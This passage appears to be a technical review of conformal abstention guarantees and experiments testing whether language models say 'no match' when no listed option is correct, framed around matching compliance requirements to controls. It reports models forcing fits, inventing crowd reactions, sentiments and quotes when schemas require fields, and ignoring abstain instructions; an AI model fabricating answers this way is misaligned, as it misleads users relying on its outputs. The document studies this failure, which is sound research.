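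As the arithmetic predicts, with a 5% bound the system abstained on every question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions, and began to answer when it had 20. Without the extra 1 in the formula, it could answer with only 10 calibration questions, but when it used the expected match count, 7.9% of test questions then received a wrong answer, above the 5% bound.

The bound also depends on the method used to identify wrong answers. For Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro compared each answer with the reference, and a hand check of 100 of these comparisons found four mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points. The measured rate was 3.5%, so the true rate could be as high as 8.5%, above the 5% bound.

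In a matching task, the model would name a control eleven times, and the system would withhold the link when the answers disagreed. This would catch unstable choices but not a near-miss control that the model names every time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement cannot reveal an error the model is completely sure of. Also, a system that withholds a link is abstaining rather than reporting that no control matches.

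### Guarantees for the answers a model does give

The 2024 bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, but a user sees only the answers. On TriviaQA with the 10% bound and the expected match count, 7.1% of questions got a wrong answer and 34.7% got any answer, so about 20% of the answers were wrong. With the looser 20% bound, more questions got a wrong answer, but only about 16% of the answers were wrong.

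In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus on the probability that an answer is correct given that the model answers. They begin with a *participation guarantee*. The system sorts the uncertainty scores of n calibration questions and sets the threshold at the quantile for a target answer rate a. The model then answers a new question with probability between a and a + 1/(n + 1). This step uses only the uncertainty scores, so the calibration questions don't need known correct answers.

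The *conditional correctness guarantee* adds labels. Let c be the number of calibration questions that the model got right, and s a lower bound on the probability that a correct answer passes the threshold. Bayes' rule gives

P(correct, given an answer) ≥ s / (a + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Suppose the model got 600 of 999 calibration questions right, the target answer rate is 50%, and at least 70% of correct answers pass the threshold. The bound is 0.7/0.501 × 600/999, or about 84%, compared with 60% accuracy if the model answered every question. The gain comes entirely from s, so the method depends on a score that gives correct answers low uncertainty.

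The guarantee is weaker than the word suggests because one step in the derivation treats the calibration accuracy c/n as the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about five percentage points, and the bound changes in proportion.

The "geometry" in the title refers to the score. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers update. Xu and colleagues measure how much the parts of each layer that are thought to store facts contribute to the vector, how far they rotate it, and whether it ends up pointing in a direction typical of questions the model gets right. A small trained program combines these measurements with the model's token probabilities.

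Across six datasets of factual, scientific, commonsense and mathematical questions, this score had the highest average conditional correctness of the methods compared, but at a measured 75.0%, one answer in four was still wrong. With the small model Gemma 3 4B, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 60% for a standard probability score. On CommonsenseQA, the two scores were nearly equal, at 72% and 71%. The three models tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's internals and a good deal of labelled data. The experiments used 80% of that data to build the score and 10% for calibration.

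Risk control cannot be applied directly to the error rate among answers, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. If two of ten answers are wrong, the error rate is 20%, and withholding one of the correct answers raises it to 22%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that when a stricter threshold can increase the loss, the original method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a guarantee for this case, at the price of some slack. Suppose that a user wants at most a share α of the answers to be wrong, and that the system uses the lowest threshold that achieves this on the calibration set. Then

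P(correct, given an answer) ≥ 1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K measures how many places the threshold can move in the sorted list of scores when one item is removed, and E[K] is its average. If α is 5% and E[K] is 5, the guaranteed accuracy is about 94% with 999 calibration items but only 85.5% with 99. K tends to be small when the score ranks answers well. Users have to estimate it, and Angelopoulos suggests doing so by repeatedly resampling the calibration data.

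Tuning a threshold on held-out data does not by itself provide any of these guarantees. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds this way and explicitly does not claim conformal validity.

### How a bound can hold while every gap disappears

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requirements have no matching control. A model links all 1,000 and picks the right control for each of the 950 that have one. Its total error is 5%, so it meets a 5% bound on wrong answers. It also meets a 95% guarantee on conditional correctness, because 95% of the answers it gave are right. Yet it forced a match for all 50 requirements that had none, so its no-match recall is zero.

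Both guarantees average over all items, and no-match items are too rare here to affect the average much. The 99-item threshold avoids this problem because its 5% limit applies to no-match items alone, so it would allow at most 2.5 forced fits among the 50 on average. Statisticians call such a guarantee *label-conditional* because it holds separately for each class of answer. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, note that these guarantees typically need many labelled examples per class. That is feasible for two classes, "has a match" and "has none", but hardly for each of tens of thousands of diagnosis codes.

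The 5% limit also holds if the proportion of no-match items changes, although the links become less reliable as those items become more common. But the limit applies to the average across all no-match items. If four-fifths of them are easy, like the visitor badges, and the matcher forces 1% of these, it can force 21% of the difficult remainder and still average 5%. A company that cares about the difficult group can calibrate a separate threshold for it, using 99 items from that group. It cannot do the same for each individual requirement because, as Xie and colleagues explain, a guarantee for every possible input requires stronger assumptions or infinite data.

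### When new items differ from the calibration items

Easy calibration items are a serious risk because they can make the threshold too low. If all 99 resembled the visitor badge rule, their best scores might stay below 0.4, and so would the threshold. The matcher would then link a requirement for quarterly access reviews to the yearly review, a near-miss control that scores 0.8. The theorem would still hold even if the matcher forced a link for every item of this kind, because it covers only new items exchangeable with the 99. Seeded gaps, which are no-match items planted on purpose, can supply the missing hard cases if they are as hard as the real gaps.

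Adding controls to the catalogue also causes problems, because an item without a match then has more chances to score highly against a wrong control. If the catalogue grows from 50 controls to 500, and the new ones score like the old ones and independently of them, the forced-fit rate at the old threshold rises from 5% to about 40%. Some of the 99 requirements may also gain a genuine match. If they stay in the calibration set as "no match", their high scores push the recalculated threshold up and cause more false no-matches. After a large update, somebody has to recheck the labels and rescore every item.

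Calibration can fail even when the items stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, kept the questions fixed but changed the context in which models answered them. The share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 90% to 74%, and from 87% to 47% in a group of low-confidence questions. A new prompt or model version can also change the scores, so either is a reason to recalibrate.

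If the mix of items has changed in a known way, *importance weighting* can help by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses this method to extend its guarantees to shifted data. But weighting cannot add near-misses that the calibration set lacks, and it would not have fixed the failure Hu and Su found, because their questions had not changed.

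### What an empty prediction set means

Conformal prediction is best known for producing sets. Here, the prediction set contains every control that scores at least 0.55, the threshold from the requirements that have a match. If a right control exists, the set is guaranteed to include it at least 95% of the time. The set is sometimes empty, which looks like a report that nothing matches.

An empty set may be only weak evidence of a gap. Among the 950 requirements that have a control, the guarantee permits up to 47 or 48 empty sets on average. At that limit, if 30 of the 50 real gaps also produce empty sets, fewer than four in ten empty sets are real gaps. The proportion is higher if gaps are more common or if the score better separates requirements that have a control from those that don't.

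A set with controls in it does not show that a match exists either, because the guarantee does not cover no-match items, whose sets may be full of near-misses. Xie and colleagues analyse a similar failure, in which new items have labels that never occurred in the calibration data. In one of their examples, the next item has a 50% chance of having a new label, so sets built from the known labels can include the right one at most half the time, short of the 90% target. They add a "joker", a placeholder for any label not yet seen, to the set whenever a statistical test cannot rule out a new label. The joker is not quite a "no match" answer, since a label can be missing from the calibration data and still be in the catalogue.

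For a matching task, the company can allow "no match" as a member of the set. Using its two thresholds, it includes every control that scores at least 0.55, and adds "no match" if the best score is no higher than 0.82. Items with a match and items without one then each have their own 95% guarantee. If the best score is 0.4, the set contains only "no match", and the item can go into the gap report. If the best score is 0.7, the set contains one or more controls plus "no match", and the item needs a reviewer.

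The set is never empty with these two thresholds, but it can be if the score separates the two kinds of item so well that the thresholds swap places, for example 0.5 for including "no match" and 0.7 for including a control. A requirement with a best score of 0.6 then scores higher than nearly all the known gaps and lower than nearly all the known matches, so a person should look at it before anyone records a gap.

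## Experiments that remove the correct option

Researchers can turn any multiple-choice question into a no-match item by deleting the correct option. The original question serves as a control, showing whether the model can find the answer when it is listed. Some studies replace the correct option with "none of the above". Others delete it without a replacement, and only some of these tell the model that it may reject every option.

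The better studies also measure false no-matches, by checking how often the model rejects a list that does contain the right answer.

### Early tests, on models since replaced

The 2024 and 2025 studies tested models that are now outdated, so their comparisons between conditions are more useful than their absolute scores.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options, to exclude failures caused by not knowing the answer. The questions came from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, GPT-4o chose it about 60% of the time. LLaMA 3 70B, an open model from Meta, chose it 23% of the time on MMLU and 25% on MedMCQA.

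Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may pick the option it finds least incorrect without judging that option to be right. They tested this by turning each option into a separate true-or-false question. On MMLU, LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. They also replaced right answers with meaningless characters and told the models they could respond "no answer". GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions.

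A third test measured how confident the models were when they accepted an option as true. Their confidence in the most plausible wrong option was 84% to 99% of their confidence in the right one. These figures overstate how close the two usually are, because the average for wrong options covers only those the model had mistakenly accepted. The true-or-false results are better evidence for the hypothesis. They suggest that a model could rank 50 controls well and still be poor at deciding whether the top one meets the requirement.

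In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave the models only wrong answers to choose from, with no option for rejecting them. In one prompt, the question is 0 + 0, the options are 1 and 4, and the instruction is to respond solely with A or B. A response counted as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum anyway. The prompts came in three versions: one with a warning that the answer might not be listed, one with no hint, and one that required a choice even if both options were wrong. The table shows success rates for simple arithmetic, with accuracy on ordinary questions in the last column.

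| Model | Warning | No hint | Must choose | Right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, pretrained only | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after post-training | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, pretrained only | 99% | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 30% | 12% | 43% | 86% |
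| DeepSeekMath-7B, with reinforcement learning added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A one-sentence warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0% to 99%, so the model could detect the problem. The same warning barely changed GPT-4o's score.

The effect of post-training seems to depend on what the training rewards. Qwen2-Math's score fell from 99% before post-training to 16% after it, which suggests that training a model to be helpful teaches it to force a fit. But DeepSeekMath's score fell from 92% to 12% with instruction tuning, then rose to 100% after reinforcement learning from feedback.

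These scores also partly depend on how strictly a model follows instructions, because a model told to respond solely with A or B must break that instruction to succeed. Pretrained models have had less training in following instructions. In tests by Góral and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B succeeded 80% of the time on average across six wordings of the instruction, compared with 42.5% for the original wording. Dropping the instruction also raised scores, and so did asking for step-by-step reasoning, with reported gains of more than 85%.

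Models given the same instruction behaved very differently, so obedience alone doesn't explain the results. When random nouns such as "chair" and "apple" replaced the numbers, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one of them every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and the pretrained Qwen2-Math always objected. Góral and colleagues report that larger models did better, but size did not reliably predict success. With no hint, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded 60% of the time, more than the 405-billion-parameter version.

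In a smaller test with 50 lists of unsafe or blatantly wrong advice, GPT-4o refused 88% of the time when given no hint. Also without a hint, it had objected to none of the sums that lacked a correct option. A model that reliably refuses harmful options may therefore still accept a list with no right answer.

In early 2025, two larger studies replaced right answers across most of MMLU. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) tested 16 models on MMLU and a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, with "none of the others" in place of the right answer. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. On the English MMLU questions, the reasoning model o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. Random guessing would earn 25% on questions with four options, so GPT-3.5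 Turbo's score means it was avoiding "none of the others", not just failing to work out the answer.

The second study, *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested 28 models with "none of the above" in place of the right answer and, as a control, in place of a wrong one. When it replaced the right answer, accuracy typically dropped by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, went from 90.1% to 60.3%. When it replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to the originals, so the models struggled only when they had to choose the phrase.

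Performance fell least in mathematics. The abstract reports drops of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics. The body of the paper gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics, but the order is the same. Tam and colleagues explain that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem first and then find that it isn't among the options. In business ethics, it has to weigh each option on its merits, which is much closer to deciding whether a control satisfies a regulation.

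When "none of the above" became the right answer, the probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to its chosen option fell by only about 0.03 on average, so its confidence was little indication that the correct answer was missing.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer questions but had a clinician check each one. The researchers replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam set, and kept the 68 for which the clinician confirmed that this option was now correct.

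| Model | Original questions | After replacement | Net loss, of 68 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 26 |

The paper's text assigns some of these drops to different models, but the counts in its table add up. All six models wrote out their reasoning, and the two trained specifically for reasoning had the smallest drops. With only 68 questions, the gaps between neighbouring models in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom models is large.

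Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns more than they reason. A forced fit alone can't show that, because a model can reason its way to the right answer and still choose a different one from the list.

### Newer generative models

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* gives an example of a model forcing a fit. Jinhyeok Kim and Hye-Young Jung asked GPT-5-mini for the sum of an infinite series. The model calculated about 1.582 and chose 1.581 from the list. After they deleted that option, it calculated the same value and chose 1.618, which it described as the closest choice. They had instructed it to answer ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct.

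Kim and Jung's main test used 1,118 mathematics questions, each with nine options left after the correct one was deleted. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0. To separate forced fits from missing knowledge, they also did a separate analysis of the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when the correct option was present. The last column of the table shows how often each model forced a fit on those questions.

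| Model | Accuracy, right option listed | Rejected the list after deletion | Forced fits on questions it reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

These are much better results than those of 2024, though the questions and prompts also differ. The three companies have released newer models since, and GPT-5 and the Gemini model ran at low reasoning settings. These results are also for mathematics, and results on a mix of subjects were worse. On 340 such questions, GPT-5-mini rejected only 53.5% of the lists and forced a fit on 42% of the questions it had reliably solved. Those lists had three remaining options instead of nine, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

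The wording of the instruction mattered more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. With an instruction that explained only the scoring, Gemini 3.0 Flash forced a fit on 31% of the questions it reliably solved. The rate was 33% when the instruction told it to abstain when unsure, and 9% when the instruction told it to abstain if no choice was correct. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference to any model.

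The scoring rule may have had little effect partly because it favors guessing. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 33%. A model could reasonably choose the nearest value if it predicts that the examiner might accept it.

Kim and Jung offered abstention only after deleting the right option, so their results don't show how often models abstain when the right option is present. *DialToM* (2026), a test of how well models forecast the course of a conversation, did measure these false no-matches. Its five models chose "none of the above" correctly on 53% to 99% of the items where it was right, and wrongly on 0% to 11% of the items used to check for false no-matches. Mistral Nemo, the weakest model on the main task, chose it correctly 73% to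 86% of the time and wrongly 4% to 11% of the time. If the models had chosen it simply because they couldn't work out the answer, the two rates would have been much closer.

A model can correctly reject every option for the wrong reasons. *RealFin* (2026) used finance and accounting exam questions that lacked necessary information, which made "none of the above" the right answer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose it for 87% of the English questions, but its reasoning was correct for only 12%. It typically assumed a value for the missing figure and treated the question as complete. A gap report could likewise be right that nothing matches but wrong about what is missing, and somebody might then build the wrong control.

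Video models perform much worse. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, deleted the right answer from questions about video clips. On one of their two test sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "none of the above" 34% of the time, and ten open models did so 8% to 41% of the time. When the prompt simply asked for an answer from the list, no model objected more than 2.4% of the time. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025.

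Having Qwen3-VL check each option against the video before answering raised its rate of choosing "none of the above" from 17% to 48%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67% to 64%, and its average response grew from about 8 tokens to over 1,000. Showing the models more frames of each video raised their accuracy on the original questions but made them less likely to detect that the correct option was missing.

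### Random lists and near-miss lists

A list of random options is easy to reject, but searching a real catalogue tends to produce near misses, because the search returns the entries that most resemble the item. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* compares the two kinds of list. Its author, Rushab Munot, tested three *decision models*: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. These models take a query and a list of choices and return a probability for each choice instead of writing text.

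Munot built lists with no correct choice either by drawing choices at random from elsewhere in the dataset or by keeping only a question's own wrong choices. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which of two tennis players is older. Its wrong choices are passages about tournaments that one of them played in, and none gives a date of birth. He used lists with and without a "none of the above" choice.

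| List without a right choice | Chose "none of the above" when offered | Mean confidence when not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 93% to 98% | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Random HotpotQA passages | 100% | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| A tool question's own wrong tools | not tested | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| A HotpotQA question's own wrong passages | 79% to 88% | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Articles in human rights cases | 7% to 37% | 0.83 to 0.87 |

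The HotpotQA rows give the cleanest comparison. When the options were random passages, all three models rejected the list about 100% of the time, rounded to the nearest percentage point. When the options were the wrong passages that came with each question, the models forced a fit 12% to 21% of the time. A company that tested its matcher only on unrelated passages would have missed this problem.

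In the human rights cases, the models had to say which of ten listed articles of the European Convention a state had violated. The test used 153 cases in which the state had violated none of them. Jev chose "none of the above" for 37% of these cases, Luna for 17% and d1 for 7%. One likely reason for the low rates is resemblance, because the facts of a case can closely concern an article without amounting to a violation. But the models also had to predict a court's judgment, which is difficult. And 847 of the 1,000 cases in the full test set did involve a violation, so a model that always names an article is usually right to name one. Munot did not run a version with random articles, which could have separated these causes.

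The video tests gave similar results. Wang and colleagues used a text-similarity model to compare the wrong options with the deleted answer. The average similarity was 0.78 for questions about the timing or order of events and 0.66 for other questions. Most of the open models were also less likely to notice a missing answer in the timing and order questions. Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" for 9% of one group of timing questions, compared with 17% of all questions, even though its ordinary accuracy was higher in that group (80% against 67%). The questions in that group were not simply harder, so the similar options are a plausible explanation.

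The models' confidence did not reliably show whether a list contained a right tool. Without an escape option, the decision models were about as confident in a wrong tool from a random list as in one from the question's own list. Munot also tried removing only one of two right tools. Jev's average probability for the remaining right tool then rose from 0.11 to 0.71. When no right tool was left, the average probability of its top choice, which was always wrong, was 0.80. That figure is larger by construction because it averages the highest probability on each list, but no threshold near these values could reliably distinguish the two cases.

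A low probability doesn't show that a choice is wrong, either. When a list held several right choices, the best threshold for separating them from the rest was between 0.02 and 0.08, and it recovered the exact set in only 34% to 64% of cases. The models often ranked the choices correctly but gave nearly all the probability to one of them. In the tennis example, a reader needs both players' dates of birth, but Jev gave one passage 0.93 and the other 0.07. A compliance tool with a threshold of 0.25 would discard a second control that meets the requirement.

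Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each choice removes the competition between choices and in principle lets a model answer "no" to all of them. But this method recovered the exact set less often in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was d1 on the human rights cases, where exact recovery rose from 48% to 54%.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer 46% of the lists of random choices and 4% to 5% of the other lists, without giving a reason. Munot resent one refused request several times, changing one thing each time. The model answered when he added a fitting passage or a "none of the above" choice, or changed the query to one that a listed passage did fit. In that case, at least, the refusal behaved like a "no match" answer. A pipeline still shouldn't record refusals as "no match", because the model also refused 1,374 lists made up entirely of copies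 of a right choice.

### Exam candidates and eyewitnesses

People also pick an answer when none is correct. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and 3 with no right answer. On average, they got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right and spotted 2.02 of the 3 trick questions. The paper concludes that over 80% of the participants struggled, but its figures contradict this. Most of the misses came from 14 people who spotted none of the trick questions. The other 36 must then have spotted 101 of their 108, so at most 21 of the 50 people (42%) missed any.

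Góral and colleagues suspect that models pick up such habits from human-rated training data. They sampled 50 examples from a filtered part of a widely used human preference dataset and judged over 40% of the preferred answers to be wrong. They did not test whether training on those answers causes forced fits.

Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average exam score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the right answer. This 32% drop is within the range that Tam and colleagues found for language models. Earlier studies also found that students who lack the knowledge can reach "none of the above" by elimination, much as GPT-OSS-20B rejected lists without detecting what the question lacked.

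Police line-ups are a closer parallel to matching, because the culprit may not be in the line-up. Tam and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Wells, who found that witnesses tend to pick somebody even when they should pick nobody. A witness who compares the people in a line-up with each other will always find one who looks most like the culprit, just as a matcher that only compares controls with each other will always find a best one. This similarity in behaviour doesn't show that people and models make the mistake for the same reason.

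### Ambiguous deletions, memorised questions and exam habits

Deleting the marked answer sometimes leaves another correct or defensible option on the list. Kim and Jung found a question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots whose marked answer was 1:04, but the list also included 15:60, which is also correct. Tam and colleagues describe a question whose answer is "a fetus". When that option is removed, "an embryo" becomes defensible because it names the stage just before.

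Faulty labels and second acceptable answers are common enough to distort results. Kim and Jung excluded 10% of their mathematics questions and 15% of the mixed ones for these reasons, and GPT-5's forced-fit rate on the mathematics questions fell from 17.5% to 11.6%. The clinician in the MedQA study approved only 68 of 100 questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95% of MMLU, so some of the forced fits they counted were probably reasonable answers. Tam and colleagues filtered more strictly, but they relied mainly on GPT-4o to select suitable questions, and human checkers agreed with it on only 72% of a sample.

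Memorisation may also contribute to the drop. A model that saw a public exam question in training may look for the remembered answer and choose another option when it is missing. The private questions used by Sánchez Salido and colleagues allow a rough check. Accuracy fell by 50% on those and by 57% on MMLU, so memorisation can explain only a small part of the drop, unless the two sets also differ in how easy their questions are to reject. The researchers also expected larger drops in a question's original language, because models are more likely to have seen that version. On MMLU, though, only 8 of the 16 models dropped more in English than in the Spanish translation.

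Exams also teach their own habits. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that "none of the others" is frequently an option in exams but tends not to be the answer, and a model may have learned to avoid it. If so, the same model might behave better with a catalogue, where nothing resembles an exam. The evidence for a dislike of the phrase itself is mixed. Tam and colleagues tried other wordings on three small models, and "answer not found" did worse than "none of the above" on all three. (Further training on such questions did help one of them.)

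A broader exam habit is to assume that a right answer must be on the list. In a second example from Kim and Jung, GPT-5-mini worked out that the answer to a problem about networks was 3 and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then chose 6, the answer to a better-known problem, reasoning that this must have been the intended one. That is a sensible guess when an exam has a misprint. It doesn't work for the 40 requirements without a control in a compliance review, because nobody intended any of the 50 controls to meet them.

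These experiments also keep the item intact, but in practice the evidence may be missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave four models a blank image, an unrelated photo or no image and asked them to grade a mammogram. On a standard scale for suspicious findings, two of the models chose "none of the above" 75% to 100% of the time. A third did so only for the unrelated photo. The fourth, MedGemma, assigned a grade every time.

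## Experiments that change only the answer format

A second kind of experiment keeps the item and the question the same and changes only the answer format. Some formats don't include a "no match" option, so a model that would say in prose that nothing matches may pick an entry instead.

### How a schema limits the answer

In a schema, a *required* field must appear in the output. An *enum* is a closed list of permitted values, such as the company's 50 control names. A *nullable* field also accepts null. A field can be both required and nullable. In *Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that gives feedback on argumentative writing, the model must output every field but can set the fields for quoted excerpts to null.

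A model can ignore a schema that appears only in the prompt. *Constrained decoding* enforces the schema, and *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominant technology for structured output. As Ferguson and colleagues explain, the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next. The decoder then blocks all other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

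Suppose a model has to name the control that meets the requirement "visitors must wear badges", but no control does. The table shows how its answer might begin under three rules.

| Start of the answer | No constraint | Control names only | Control names or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no matching control" | 60% | blocked | blocked |
| null | 10% | blocked | 25% |
| A control name | 30% | 100% | 75% |

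The model reports the gap 70% of the time when its output is unconstrained, but always forces a fit when the decoder allows only control names. Adding null to the list helps less than you might expect, because the model would have phrased most of its "no match" answers in other words, which the decoder blocks. A prompt that tells the model to write null would shift some of the probability from those wordings to null.

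*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that constraints generally improve answers because they remove invalid outputs and shift probability toward valid ones. Constraints can improve an answer this way only when the correct answer is on the permitted list.

### PhantomFill: one question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when a form asks for information missing from the input. One input is a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people reacted. Any concrete description is invented, so a program can score the JSON answers by checking whether the fields hold a value.

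Usman used 40 such posts and asked the same question in three formats:

- **Prose**, two to four sentences long.
- **JSON with an escape option**, in which every field accepts "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **JSON with required fields**, which has an enum for sentiment, a list with a minimum number of entries and a field for a representative quote, but no escape option.

PhantomFill has two metrics. The *coerced fabrication rate* is the share of outputs in the third format that give concrete values for fields nobody could fill. The *escape utilization rate* is one minus the fabrication rate in the second format, so it also rises when a model refuses in prose instead of choosing the escape option.

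The table shows how often each model invented an answer. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus in the two JSON formats, which had 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape option | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
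| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Five other open models | 95% to 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference was clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the answers with an escape option, and in every answer with required fields. The 95% intervals, 0% to 13% for prose and 91% to 100% for required fields, are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. GPT-5.5 could evidently detect that the replies were missing, but the required sentiment field had no accurate value for a missing reply, so the 100% rate shows that the model filled in the form instead of breaking its rules.

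The Claude models behaved very differently. Haiku rejected the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not complete the form. When asked for prose, however, it had invented reactions in 55% of its answers. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet invented a reaction at least 90% of the time in every format. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not size. The results rule out a simple effect of size within this family, but the experiment did not vary training, so it cannot identify the cause.

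The format could not have made much difference for most of the open models, because six of the nine already invented reactions in at least 92% of their prose answers. Usman writes in the abstract that all nine ignored the escape option, but Gemma 4 26B used it. Its fabrication rate was 88% in prose, 60% with a schema that included the option, and 100% with a schema that did not.

Usman then ran five open models with constrained decoding, to check that the escape option was available. In about 200 trials, the decoder permitted "insufficient_evidence" or null in each field, but the models never used either for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used "insufficient_evidence" 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was. A typical output of this kind still contained a "positive" sentiment, three themes and a quoted reaction that nobody wrote.

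Usman reads this as the models refusing to use the option when it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that these models don't recognise that the evidence is missing. All five had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, where they could have written anything. Either way, adding an escape option to the schema is not enough for these models.

### Enums, text fields and broken forms

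The second set of inputs is 20 support tickets. Each lists details such as the call's length and priority, but where the customer's words should be, it has a note that nobody transcribed the audio. GPT-5.5 invented something for every ticket when the fields were required, but invented nothing when it answered in prose or had an escape option.

GPT-5.5 chose a value for the customer's sentiment, an enum field, in all 20 tickets. In one case, it inferred that the customer was "frustrated" from the high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of the 20 tickets but never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A field for the matching control is usually an enum, so it carries the same risk as the sentiment field.

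On the ticket task, none of the three Claude models invented anything in any format. Sonnet had made up a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials with required fields, but it always refused to make up a customer's reaction. Usman suggests that training may lead models to treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than making a claim about a crowd, but notes that the ticket form also demands a verbatim quote, which makes the invention more obvious. A developer who had tested Sonnet only on tickets would have thought it safe for both tasks. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the models that refused were not simply refusing every ticket.

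An honest answer that breaks the schema can disrupt the software that reads it, a problem Usman calls the *refusal tax*. Software that expects JSON treats Haiku's explanation as a crash. If the program then retries until it gets valid output, it discards the honest replies and keeps the first invented one. A model that invents an answer 13% of the time, and otherwise breaks the schema, has about an even chance of inventing an answer within five independent attempts. On the tickets, Opus instead returned JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which still breaks the required schema but can be read by a program. Of all the configurations, only GPT-5.5 with an escape option never invented an answer and never broke the schema.

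Usman put the schema in the commercial models' prompts and did not use constrained decoding. Haiku's refusals depended on being able to write prose, which a strict decoder would prevent, so its 0% may not carry over to a pipeline that enforces the schema.

### When the prompt and the schema disagree

Usman also added a system instruction that told the models not to infer sentiment and to say when no reaction data existed. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had reduced the rate of invented answers in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, which still invented an answer every time. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it set every field to null, and Opus did well with or without the instruction.

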